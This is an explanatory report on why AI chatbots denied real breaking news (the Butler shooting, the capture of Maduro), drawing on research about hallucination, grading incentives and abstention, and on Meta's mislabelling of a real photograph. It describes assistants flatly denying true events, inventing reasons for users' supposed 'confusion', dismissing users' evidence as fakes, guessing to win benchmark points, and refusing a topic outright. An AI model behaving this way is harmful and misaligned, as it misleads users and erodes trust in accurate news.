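Searches take time and computing power, so assistants do not run one for every question. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism for the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how automated systems decide whether to search based on signals in the question and its context. Companies do not disclose how this routing works, and it probably changes often. A system may wrongly treat the model's training text as enough for a question that only recent news can answer.

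An assistant can easily fail to recognise that a question needs a search. "What is the weather in Butler?" plainly needs current information, but "Was Trump shot?" contains no date and concerns a man who appears throughout the training text. A routing system that checks only whether the model has plenty of material on the subject would skip the search. To recognise a recent event, the system needs a hint in the question's wording or information about the event from another source.

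A search can also return nothing useful. The search engine may not have indexed the first reports, or the assistant may have turned the question into a poor query and received old articles about the same person. If the search worked, an empty result some hours after a supposed attack on a famous politician would be real evidence against it, but the model may have no way to check whether the search worked.

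Search results reach the model as text in its prompt, along with the user's question, while the model's memory is in its parameters. How much weight each gets depends on how the company trained and instructed the model. Some distrust of the prompt is useful, because web pages contain hoaxes and users paste in false claims. But a true report of a shocking new event can look much like a hoax when the training text contains nothing like it, so the model may dismiss accurate results as rumour.

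Even if all of this goes wrong, the model could avoid denying the event by replying that its information ends in December 2023 and that it cannot confirm anything later.

### When silence counts as evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how reasoning that is usually sound can lead to a denial. Suppose the chance of an attempt on a particular candidate's life in some period is 1 in 1,000, and a user is 500 times more likely to ask about an attempt if one has occurred than if none has. Now a user asks about one.

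Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds of an attempt start at 1 to 999. The question is 500 times likelier if there was an attempt, so the odds become 500 to 999, a probability of about 33 per cent. At that probability, an assistant should neither confirm nor deny the attempt.

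Suppose the model also treats having no memory of an attempt as evidence. There would be only a 1 per cent chance of finding no trace in the training text if an attempt had happened before the cutoff, whereas finding none would be certain if there had been no attempt. The lack of any trace therefore divides the odds of an attempt by 100, to 5 to 999, and the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent, which makes a flat denial look reasonable.

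| Evidence taken into account | Probability, if the event would predate the cutoff | Probability, if the event would postdate the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The user's question | 33% | 33% |
| The question and the silent memory | 0.5% | 33% |

The last step is valid only for events before the cutoff. Training text that ends in December 2023 contains no reports of a shooting in July 2024, whether or not one happened, so the absence of reports is not evidence either way and the probability should stay at 33 per cent.

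Language models do not do this sum, and realistic figures might be very different. The example is useful because the step that fails here gives the right answer to many other questions. If a user asks about a 2019 attempt on Trump's life that appears nowhere in the training text, the user is almost certainly mistaken, and a good assistant should say so. A model that does this will also tell users they are mistaken about the Butler shooting, unless it considers that the shooting may have happened after its training text ends.

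Models are poor at judging where their information ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test of OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data ends in about 2023, on recurring events whose title-holders change. Base models, which have been through only the first large stage of training, named the title-holder at the cutoff for 4 per cent of prompts and an earlier one for 81 per cent. They named no valid title-holder for the other 15 per cent, and they never declined to answer. These models therefore tended to answer as if the present were some time before their cutoff, probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains little about the last months it covers.

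Further training on example conversations greatly changed this behaviour, and the resulting models declined 54 per cent of the prompts and hallucinated on only 5 per cent. Developers can evidently teach a model to decline, but it is easier to tell that an answer may be out of date when the question is about the latest title-holder than when it is about whether an attack was real.

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the cutoff its developer states. A model's failure to mention an event near that date is therefore hard to interpret, even for the developer. This uncertainty matters little for the Butler shooting, which happened well after the stated cutoff of Meta AI's model.

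### Why models guess

Common methods of grading language models also encourage denials. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In one demonstration, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

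Some errors arise during pretraining, before any exam. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model whose probabilities match the training text will make mistakes on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate that depends on how many of them appear only once in that text. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect such a model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them. An event that happened after the text was collected does not appear in it at all. But their proof applies only if users' questions resemble the training text, and questions about later events may differ from it a great deal. They treat that mismatch, called distribution shift, as a separate cause of error and give no formula for it. Their theory gives a reason to expect mistakes about the Butler shooting, but it does not predict how many there would be or that they would be denials.

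Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading applies more directly. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth allowed partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

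In the Butler example, a model that correctly gave no weight to its lack of any memory of an attempt would put the probability of one at 33 per cent. The answer "there was no attempt" would then have a 67 per cent chance of being right and an expected score of 0.67 points, compared with 0.33 for "there was an attempt" and zero for "I don't know". Right-or-wrong grading therefore favours a denial even when the model has judged the evidence correctly.

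Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the instructions. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. The deduction for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9, although the paper prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold, apparently by mistake. If the model is 67 per cent confident in a denial, giving it has a positive expected score at the 0.5 threshold. At 0.75 the expected score is negative, so the model would do better to say that it does not know.

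The deduction discourages answers that a model rates as doubtful, so it does much less to stop a model that has treated its lack of any memory of the attack as evidence that none happened. Such a model would assign a probability of 99.5 per cent to there having been no attempt. Even if a wrong answer lost 9 points, it would expect to score about 0.95 points by denying the attack. The deduction would have to reach about 200 points before "I don't know" became the better choice.

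In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the confidence estimates themselves. They argue that rewarding only correctness often makes a model's confidence less accurate and increases its wrong answers on other kinds of problem. Their method has the model state its confidence and adds a Brier score to the reward. This score penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A false denial given with 99.5 per cent confidence would incur a penalty of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, while the same denial at 67 per cent would incur 0.45. They report that both accuracy and the confidence estimates improved.

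Either scheme can correct denials of recent events only if the developer includes such events in the training questions. If every question has an answer that predates the cutoff, the model will usually earn points by assuming that an event it has no record of did not happen. It may become more careful about the birthdays of obscure people but still deny recent events.

Live search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

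### What AbstentionBench measured

A year after the Butler shooting, researchers at Meta published *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models recognise questions they should not answer directly. They tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. They counted a reply as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out a problem with the question.

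One of their six categories, "stale", covers questions about events after a model's training. The researchers built part of it from the 28 October and 18 December 2024 editions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions on current affairs. If the correct answer had changed between the editions, they marked the question as one on which a model should abstain. Their main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstained. They used another language model to assess the replies, and its assessments matched human judgements 88 per cent of the time.

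Two of the tested models, Llama 3.1 70B and the much larger 405B, had also powered Meta AI in late July 2024. Their average recall across all the collections was 64 per cent and 68 per cent respectively. The small 8B version reached 66 per cent, so size made almost no difference. All three answered about a third of the questions on which they should have abstained.

Llama 3.1 8B seemed to do much better with outdated information. It abstained on 95 per cent of the stale questions, but scored only 74 per cent on a smaller selection that the researchers made for quick tests. A model from this family could evidently admit the limits of its information in many cases. On the FreshQA questions, however, models that were more accurate overall tended to abstain less.

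These scores are weak evidence about denials because of how the judge counted abstentions. In its instructions, "Leopards don't have wings" is a good abstention in reply to "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", since it corrects a false premise. "There was no assassination attempt" has the same form. Under the instructions, answers to questions about changing facts should warn of missing or outdated information, so a strict judge might still reject a flat denial. But a lenient one could count a denial of a real event as a good abstention.

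Kirichenko and colleagues also tested how training affects abstention, using Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a version after each training stage. Training on example conversations and on preferences between answers generally improved abstention, although it made the models abstain too readily on stale questions. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made abstention worse, which is consistent with the argument about guessing.

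The same problem appeared in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two of them were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were based on. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between what such models recognise internally and what they tell the user. Llama 3.1 was not a reasoning model, so these findings cannot explain Meta AI's replies in 2024, but they show that a more capable model is not necessarily more likely to say it does not know.

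### Leading questions

Both known denials by Meta AI followed leading questions, and the New York Post's question included the word "fictional". People also ask whether something is fictional when it comes from a film or a hoax, so such a question is weaker evidence of a real attack than a plain request for details. If the question were only 5 times more likely after a real attempt, instead of 500 times, the probability of a real attempt in the Bayes example would be about 0.5 per cent before accounting for the model's memory. Including "fictional" in the prompt also makes the word available for the model to use in its answer.

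The other user asked why Meta AI had detailed information about Harris's campaign but not about the attempt. A model trained to be helpful will usually answer a "why" question with a reason, but it may have no information about the real one, because it cannot inspect the rules and search software around it. "One is real and the other is fictional" would explain the difference in detail. This reconstruction is speculative, but it shows how a model could deny the attack without being instructed to.

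The user also assumed that the attempt had happened, so a model's habit of correcting false premises is relevant. When an event is recent, a model can mistake a true premise for a false one. Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent even when premises were false, abstaining on only 53 per cent of those questions in AbstentionBench. Models with this habit will therefore sometimes challenge a user's premise and sometimes accept it, and small changes in wording may determine which they do.

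Once the model has written that the attempt is fictional, it is more likely to add a sentence that supports this false claim than one that retracts it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research on this "snowballing" as a cause of hallucination.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

A more thoroughly reported case dates from 3 January 2026, when United States forces attacked Caracas, Venezuela, and captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about the raid. ChatGPT answered, "That didn’t happen," and wrote that there had been no invasion or capture.

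Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* quotes more of the exchange from Brian Barrett, Wired's executive editor. ChatGPT suggested that the user's "confusion" might come from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or mistaking sanctions and criminal charges for military action. The user was not confused, so ChatGPT was giving plausible reasons for something that had not happened, as Meta AI did when it explained the gap between Harris and Trump.

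Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, denied the invasion just as firmly. It replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR called this reply technically accurate because of the date, which is too generous, since the date applied only to Maduro's presidency and not to the denial of the invasion. CJR is more convincing in its larger criticism that a reply like this may persuade people who have read accurate news that someone has manipulated them.

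Other users reported similar denials. According to *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish regional newspaper Levante-EMV, ChatGPT kept denying the raid for most of the day. Users on AI forums wrote that it had dismissed their screenshots of the news as fakes or rumours. These are users' own accounts, and a screenshot from a user deserves less trust than a search result from a known news agency. Still, the accounts suggest that accurate evidence in the prompt was not always enough to override what the model had learned in training.

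Questions that assumed the raid had happened could also produce a denial. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked four assistants whether such an action would be legal under international law. Gemini, Perplexity and Grok addressed the legal question directly, but ChatGPT replied that the event was fictitious. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, the philosopher Brian Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT on 6 January why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. He reports that it "doubles down" on a false claim about recent history. Machado had won the prize, so his question, like the one about the attempt on Trump, correctly assumed that a recent event had happened.

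Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", because the models' training data ended before the raid. Sources disagree about when ChatGPT's data ended, but all the dates they give are before the raid. CJR gives September 2024 for the version that Wired used. For GPT-5.2, then the latest model, Levante-EMV gives June 2024 and Republic World gives the end of August 2025.

The Tow Center rejected Wired's explanation. On 5 January, its staff put Wired's question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center argued that ChatGPT would have been wrong both times if the cutoff were the cause. The different answers suggested that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched the web.

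A single retest two days later is limited evidence, because OpenAI could have changed the system in between. Marcus thought it had, because ChatGPT handled the question properly when he tried it a couple of hours after reading Barrett's account. But he had no direct evidence of a change, and ChatGPT would also have answered properly if it had happened to run a search. The newspaper Levante-EMV suggested, without giving a source, that the free version of ChatGPT was more likely to skip the search to save time, which could explain why some users saw denials for longer.

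Barrett's own comparison supports the Tow Center more strongly. Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake when he asked about the raid. Their models have cutoffs too, so a cutoff alone cannot explain why ChatGPT and Perplexity failed. Marcus noted that accurate reports were already online when Barrett asked, so the failing assistants must have missed them, never looked for them, or disregarded them.

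Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave Wired a partial explanation, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that something about the wording or context had led Perplexity to use less computing power on the answer, which might then have relied on old data. A safeguard against abuse may therefore have made the assistant less likely to find the truth about an event that sounded invented. Perplexity may also have searched but relied on pages from before the raid, which would be consistent with the phrase "late 2025".

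The Tow Center concluded that a company which advertises live search has sold a defective product if the assistant doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events. It argued that Wired, by reminding readers that assistants may be stuck in the past, leaves users to guard against routing decisions they can't see or control. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because engineers can expect a model without search results to be out of date, as Wired meant, and the company can still be at fault for not supplying those results.

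The seriousness of the defect depends partly on what the company promised. According to CJR, OpenAI advertises only that ChatGPT will decide whether to search based on the user's question, which leaves room for a wrong choice. Perplexity promises content "sourced from the Web in real time", so an answer based on old data breaks its promise more clearly. No system will always decide correctly whether to search, and a missed search on an obscure local story would be easier to excuse than one on the capture of a head of state.

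Faulty routing also explains only part of the failure. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have replied that its information was too old to confirm the raid, and most users would then have looked elsewhere. OpenAI would have needed to fix the routing to give them the news, but it could have avoided misleading them by training the model to recognise that having no information about January 2026 did not mean the raid had not happened.

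## How did a real photograph get a label saying it was altered?

The label spread from the doctored photograph to the real one because the two differ only in the faces of the Secret Service agents. Software has to ignore small differences to recognise cropped, blurred and re-saved copies, and here it treated the real photograph as a copy of the doctored one.

### The photograph and the fake

Evan Vucci's photograph shows Trump with his fist in the air, three agents around him and an American flag behind them. In the original, the agents have neutral expressions. On 14 July, the day after the shooting, people began sharing a version in which all three smile. DFRLab reports that True Media, a tool for detecting fakes, found substantial evidence of manipulation but could not determine whether the forger had used generative AI or ordinary editing software.

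Many people who posted the fake took it as proof that Trump had staged the attack. One X user argued that agents in real danger would look grim, so smiles made more sense at a staged event. Another, in a post that drew more than 260,000 views, joked that the agents could not keep a straight face.

Fact-checkers responded quickly. On 15 July, USA Today published its finding that someone had doctored the agents' expressions, which TheBlaze's *Facebook admits it incorrectly fact checked iconic Trump photo* quotes. The same day, Tuquero (2024), in *Image that appears to show Secret Service agents smiling*, gave the claim PolitiFact's lowest rating. The Associated Press, Vucci's employer, reached the same verdict in a check that ABC News carried in *A look at false claims around the assassination attempt*. Anyone with the original could confirm the verdict by comparing the two pictures.

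DFRLab searched X for posts containing both "Secret Service" and "smiling" between 9 July and 8 August and found 5,340, with 1.94 million views. Posts peaked at 2,541 on 14 July and again at 804 on 29 July. DFRLab thought that reports of Meta's labelling error had probably caused the second peak, so the error seems to have revived discussion of a picture that people had largely stopped talking about. The search matched words rather than images, so the totals include posts debunking the fake and may miss posts that shared it without those words.

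By late July, users were finding the label on the real photograph. AllSides' *Meta Says It Mistakenly Censored Trump Assassination Photo* describes two screenshots, one from an account called End Wokeness that showed the label on Facebook, and one from the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk that showed an Instagram post with a label citing USA Today and the news agency AFP. PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump Assassination Photo As Fake* reports that the notice described the photo as altered "in a way that could mislead people". The notice also warned that Facebook might move posts from people who repeatedly shared false information lower in the feed.

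### How near-duplicate matching works

The ordinary way to find copies of a computer file is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. It fails for pictures on social media because saving an image in another format changes the code completely. Near-duplicate matching uses a fingerprint of what the picture looks like instead:

1. A fact-checker rates an image as false or altered, and the software converts it into a fingerprint, a string of numbers that it stores in a database.
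2. When someone uploads a picture, the software calculates a fingerprint for it in the same way.
3. The software measures the distance between the new fingerprint and each stored one.
4. If a distance falls within a set threshold, the new picture gets the same fact-check label.

Meta has described one such system, SimSearchNet, in detail. It is a neural network that the company trained to detect near-exact duplicates, and Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) reported that it ran on every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day. In April 2020, Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of content about COVID-19 based on around 7,500 fact-checkers' articles, an average of nearly 6,700 labels per article.

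SimSearchNet++ followed six months later and could recognize images despite more cropping, blurring and screenshotting. Facebook claimed in *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) that the new system found more copies while raising few false alarms.

Neither Kaplan nor Meta has named the matcher that mislabelled Vucci's photograph. SimSearchNet++ or a successor is the most likely candidate, because Facebook built that line of software for fact-check labels. Facebook did not publish how it measures the distance between images, but it did publish PDQ, another image matcher it used internally, which is simple enough to show how this kind of error arises.

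PDQ shrinks a picture by averaging small areas, then represents the result as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps 256 measurements of these patterns and turns each into one bit, 1 if the measurement is above the median and 0 if not. The number of bits that differ between two pictures is called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits, as two series of 256 coin tosses would. PDQ's developers advised treating a distance of 30 or less as a confident match.

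In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), Dalins, Wilson and Boudry tested this on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. Converting the images to another format left about 95 per cent of the fingerprints unchanged and changed nearly all the rest by 2 bits. Adding a word of text usually changed fewer than 10 bits. The method performed poorly on larger edits. Cropping away more than about 5 per cent of an image usually pushed it past the threshold, and adding a large opaque logo did so in just over half of cases.

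Three altered mouths are a much smaller edit than a logo. They take up little of the picture and barely affect its broad pattern of light and dark, so PDQ would very probably count the fake and the original as the same image. A neural network could in principle learn to detect faces, but Facebook trained SimSearchNet++ to match variations of an image, which rewards ignoring most edits.

*Detecting manipulated images*, a post from Meta's research division, which is also called Meta AI, describes the opposite problem, in which edited images escape detection. The edits missed most often pasted a fragment of one photo onto another, presumably because so few pixels of the source survived. The Butler fake, by contrast, kept nearly all of the original photo's pixels.

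### Why a stricter threshold would not have been enough

Suppose the original differs from the fake by 6 bits, and a recompressed copy of the fake with an added caption differs from the fake by 10 bits. Both figures are invented, but the second fits what Dalins and colleagues measured for added text.

| Threshold | Captioned copy of the fake (10 bits away) | Original photograph (6 bits away) |
|---|---|---|
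| 30 bits | Label, correctly | Label, wrongly |
| 8 bits | No label, wrongly | Label, wrongly |
| 4 bits | No label, wrongly | No label, correctly |

The threshold must be at least 10 to label the captioned copy and below 6 to leave the original unlabeled, so no threshold does both. A threshold of 8 would label the original and miss the captioned copy. The distance measures how much of a picture has changed, but the fact-checker's verdict depended on what had changed. A caption can flip more bits than a smile does, even though it leaves the falsehood in place.

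A threshold of 4 would still catch unedited copies of the fake that were re-saved, which typically differ by 0 or 2 bits. But people routinely caption, crop and screenshot pictures, and a matcher that misses all of those versions leaves many of the copies in circulation unlabelled.

The example also suggests why the real photograph got the label only "in some cases", as Meta's spokesperson put it. Copies of the original vary too, so a tightly cropped one may have fallen outside the threshold while a full-frame one fell inside. Or Meta may have corrected some posts before others.

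PDQ is public, so anyone with the two pictures can measure the distance between them. The result would show whether PDQ could have made this mistake, but not whether Meta used it.

### What would have helped

Meta could have put the original on an exception list. The software would store the fingerprints of both pictures and label an upload only if it was closer to the fake. In the example, a re-saved copy of the original might be 2 bits from the original and 8 from the fake, so the software would not label it. The captioned fake would be 10 bits from the stored fake. If the caption flipped none of the 6 bits that separate the two pictures, the captioned fake would be 16 bits from the original, and the software would label it. If the caption flipped all 6, the captioned fake would be only 4 bits from the original, and the software would miss it. That is very unlikely, because the fingerprint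 has 256 bits.

The fact-checkers had already identified the original, so they could have supplied it with their rating. Facebook also knew about the risk. Its May 2020 post showed an image the software should not label, which was almost identical to a piece of COVID-19 misinformation but had a harmless banner in place of the false one. For a separate system that detected face mask listings, Facebook added thousands of "negative" images of things the software might mistake for a mask. An exception list would apply the same idea to a single photograph.

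Alternatively, once the software has found a match, it could line up the two pictures and compare only the part that the fact-checker had marked as changed, in this case the faces. SimSearchNet++ already made a second check on images with text by reading the words. That could distinguish two banners, but it couldn't detect a changed smile. Facebook also had a tool called ObjectDNA that focused on key objects and ignored the background. Facebook built it to find more copies of flagged material, so the company would have had to adapt it to tell two versions apart. Comparing faces would also be unreliable on small or blurred copies.

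Reviewers could not check 6,700 matches per article, but they could check the few that spread furthest. Vucci's photograph was among the most widely shared pictures of the year, so a reviewer working down from the top would have reached it early, and one decision could have cleared every close copy. Holding back labels until the review would let fakes spread unlabelled, but Meta could avoid that by labelling at once and reviewing the largest groups of matches within hours. Facebook wrote in November 2020 that it sent newly detected variations of a debunked claim to fact-checkers, so a channel to them existed. That channel was for content that made the same claim in a different form, whereas the Butler photograph needed a check for content that looked like a debunked image but made a different claim.

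The exception list would have been the simplest remedy for this picture, since everyone knew which version was real. Review is more useful for fakes that have no famous original.

### Meta's correction

On Monday 29 July, Dani Lever, Meta's public affairs director, replied on X to several conservative influencers who had complained. She called the label an error and said the fact-check of the doctored photo had also been applied to the real one. "This has been fixed and we apologize for the mistake," she wrote. Kaplan's statement the next day explained the same cause in more detail. He wrote that the technology looks for content that is "the same or almost exactly the same" as what fact-checkers have rated, and that the two photos were "only subtly (although importantly) different".

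This explanation is much stronger than the one Meta gave for the chatbot's denials. It relies on a mechanism Meta had described publicly four years earlier, and it predicts what users saw, including the USA Today article cited on the wrong picture. A fact-check label reduced a post's distribution but left it visible. Some coverage described a harsher measure. DFRLab wrote that Meta had accidentally blocked the photo's dissemination, and PetaPixel wrote that Meta had censored it.

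Meta did not report how many posts of the real photograph carried the label, or for how long. USA Today published its check two weeks before Lever's replies, so some posts could have carried the label for most of that time. Kaplan placed the problem "in the past week", which suggests a shorter period, but he may have meant only the complaints. Neither Kaplan nor Lever said whether Meta had changed the matcher or only removed the label from this one image.

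### The end of fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would drop its American fact-checkers. Sanders and Catalanello reported his argument that complex moderation systems make too many mistakes and that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". The Butler label supports the first complaint but not the second, because the software made the error. In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact*, Sanders (2025) objected that Zuckerberg had offered no examples or data, and that Meta itself had designed the notices and penalties. According to Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*, the American programme closed in April 2025, with "no new fact checks and no fact checkers", in Kaplan's words.

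In its replacement, Community Notes, a volunteer writes a note of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate it. Meta publishes the note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. A note does not reduce a post's reach, so a mistaken one would do less damage than the 2024 label.

Meta's software still looks for identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, but a note spreads to them only if enough contributors agree that it should, according to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026. Meta describes this approval step as a protection against attaching notes to irrelevant posts. In the Butler case, contributors would have had to approve attaching a note about smiling agents to a picture in which nobody smiles. This is an improvement on an automatic label, but how much of one depends on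 whether contributors look at each matched picture or approve a whole group at once, which Meta does not explain. Because the matching is limited to one app, a note on a fake on Facebook also won't spread to the same fake on Instagram.

The more serious doubt about Community Notes is how many fakes it misses. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. The figure for X, which has run a similar system for longer, was 20.5 per cent. A Meta spokesperson told him that Meta's programme was still new and labelled twice as many posts a day as the old American one.

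That claim is hard to test. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports Meta's average of 240 published notes a day, close to Mantzarlis's own count for the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many added opinion or needless context instead of checking a fact. Ten organisations may well have published fewer than 240 checks a day, but Facebook applied each check to matching posts. Between 1 March and election day in 2020, it showed warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content that Americans viewed, or roughly 700,000 a day. Unless each note was also applied to thousands of copies, the old system at its height labelled far more posts.

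The same difficulty affects a comparison in Mündges (2026). *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* compares the 900 notes that became visible in the first six months of the American programme with some 35 million labelled Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. Most of the labelled posts were presumably matches, so the gap in original checking was much smaller than the gap between these two figures.

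Notes may also come too late for an event like Butler. USA Today debunked the fake image of smiling agents one day after it appeared. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, cites a study of X in its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. In that study, notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the post. According to Boursorama's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine*, Meta says its own notes often appear faster than fact-checks did, but it had not published data that would let outsiders check this.

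In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries, where it intends to phase out fact-checking if the tests go well. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that the board wanted Meta to keep both. Fact-checkers outside the United States, including in those countries, still rate images for Meta. The company has reportedly renewed their contracts for 2026 with less money. Where their labels still spread by automatic matching, an authentic photograph can be mislabelled as Vucci's was.

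## Was it political bias?

No public evidence shows that anyone at Meta set out to help Kamala Harris by hiding the attack on Trump. But the refusals worked against only Trump, and Meta has released no records that would let outsiders check its reasons.

### The accusation

By the end of July 2024, about a hundred days before the election, Trump's supporters could point to three faults that had emerged within days of each other. Meta AI had declined to discuss the attempt on Trump's life and then described Harris's campaign at length. Facebook had labeled a real photograph of him as altered. Google's autocomplete had failed to suggest the attempt to people who began typing searches about it. Each fault made it harder to find or believe information about an event likely to win Trump sympathy.

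Cercone and Swann traced who made the accusation of political bias. On 28 July, Libs of TikTok wrote that Google was trying to "memory hole" the attempt, meaning to erase it from public memory. Donald Trump Jr. wrote the same day that Big Tech was interfering in the election "AGAIN to help Kamala Harris". Elon Musk, who owns X and had endorsed Trump, claimed that Google had a "search ban" on Trump. On 30 July, Trump told his followers on Truth Social to "go after Meta and Google" and accused both companies of trying to rig the election.

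"Again" probably refers to 2020, when Facebook suppressed a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Zuckerberg confirmed in 2022 that this followed FBI warnings about misinformation and foreign interference. The House Oversight Committee cited the episode when it announced its inquiry into the Butler replies. That history makes the suspicion understandable, but it is not evidence of what Meta's staff did in 2024.

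Kaplan had admitted the block, so the dispute is about why Meta imposed it. He denied bias but conceded that the errors "could leave people with that impression" (quoted in Fox News' *Trump says Mark Zuckerberg called to apologize about photo of assassination attempt*, 2024).

The three faults were closely related, which makes it less suspicious that they all hurt the same candidate. The shooting led to Meta's block, to the doctored photograph and to the searches that exposed Google's fault. Trump was the target of the shooting, so any mistake in handling the news from Butler was very likely to concern him. Even if the faults had been unrelated and each equally likely to hurt either candidate, there would have been a one-in-four chance that all three hurt the same one.

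### Google's missing suggestions

Google's autocomplete suggests ways to finish a query as a person types it. In late July, when people began a query about assassination attempts, it suggested Harry Truman, Gerald Ford, Ronald Reagan and Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but not Trump. Marshall (2024), a Republican senator from Kansas, asked Google why it suggested the attempt on Truman but not the one on Trump.

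Mark Isakowitz, a Google vice-president, replied on 12 August in a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2024) that the company blocked predictions about "hypothetical political violence against current figures", a rule that did not cover historical figures such as Truman. The rule usefully stops a search box from suggesting the murder of a living politician. But the attempt on Trump was no longer hypothetical after 13 July, and Google had not updated its systems, which Isakowitz called "out-of-date".

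*Google execs pressed to testify after admitting Trump assassination attempt search omissions* (Fox Business) says Google admitted that the omission was "by design". Google did make the rule deliberately, but it described the rule's effect on a real attempt as a failure. Marshall objected that Google was still treating the attempt as hypothetical on 28 July, when he raised the matter in public. He was right that two weeks was too long, since the FBI had been investigating the shooting as an assassination attempt from the day after it happened. But the delay points to neglect, and he offered no evidence that Google delayed on purpose.

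A separate fault affected names. Typing "President Donald" brought up Donald Duck and "Donald Regan". Google said the same bug affected Democrats, with "President Ba" producing "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama and "vice president K" producing no suggestion. Google chose these examples and gave no figures for how often each name failed.

Users also complained that a search for "Donald Trump" returned a box of stories headed "News about Harris - Donald Trump". Cercone and Swann repeated the search on a phone and found the same box, but the results below it were about Trump. The complainants' videos did not show those results. Google said that searches for Harris also brought up stories labelled with Trump's name. Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Cercone and Swann that a search engine is expected to return related subjects and that its algorithms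 do not treat the two candidates as opponents.

Google's rule on political violence and Meta's topic block both restricted a sensitive subject and stayed in place after the reason for them had gone. Both companies began to fix the problem around 29 July amid public complaints. But Google's rule existed before the shooting and covered all current politicians, so neglect alone could explain the missing suggestion, without anyone at Google making a decision about Trump. Meta wrote its block for this one event, so neglect could explain only why the block lasted so long.

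The harm also differed, because people who typed a full query into Google still got news about the shooting, while people who asked Meta AI the same question could get none.

### Evidence about intent

The denials are the easiest part to explain without bias, because rival assistants also got the shooting wrong when The Washington Post tested them. A weakness shared by all these products is a simpler explanation than several companies favouring the same candidate.

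That argument explains the refusals less well, because Meta imposed them itself. Google's Gemini also declined to discuss the attack when Fox News asked about it, but a Google spokesperson attributed this to a restriction on election questions that the company had announced the year before. Gemini's refusal shows that caution about politics was common in the industry, but Meta may have had a different reason for blocking discussion of a single event.

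Meta AI also made mistakes that hurt Harris. It told one of PolitiFact's testers that she had not announced a run for president, which no company trying to help her would have wanted. The deleted answer about Trump's running mate is harder to interpret. It could fit the accusation of bias, but a link to voting information replaced the answer, which suggests a filter on election questions in general. A tester could have checked by asking for the name of Biden's running mate in the same week.

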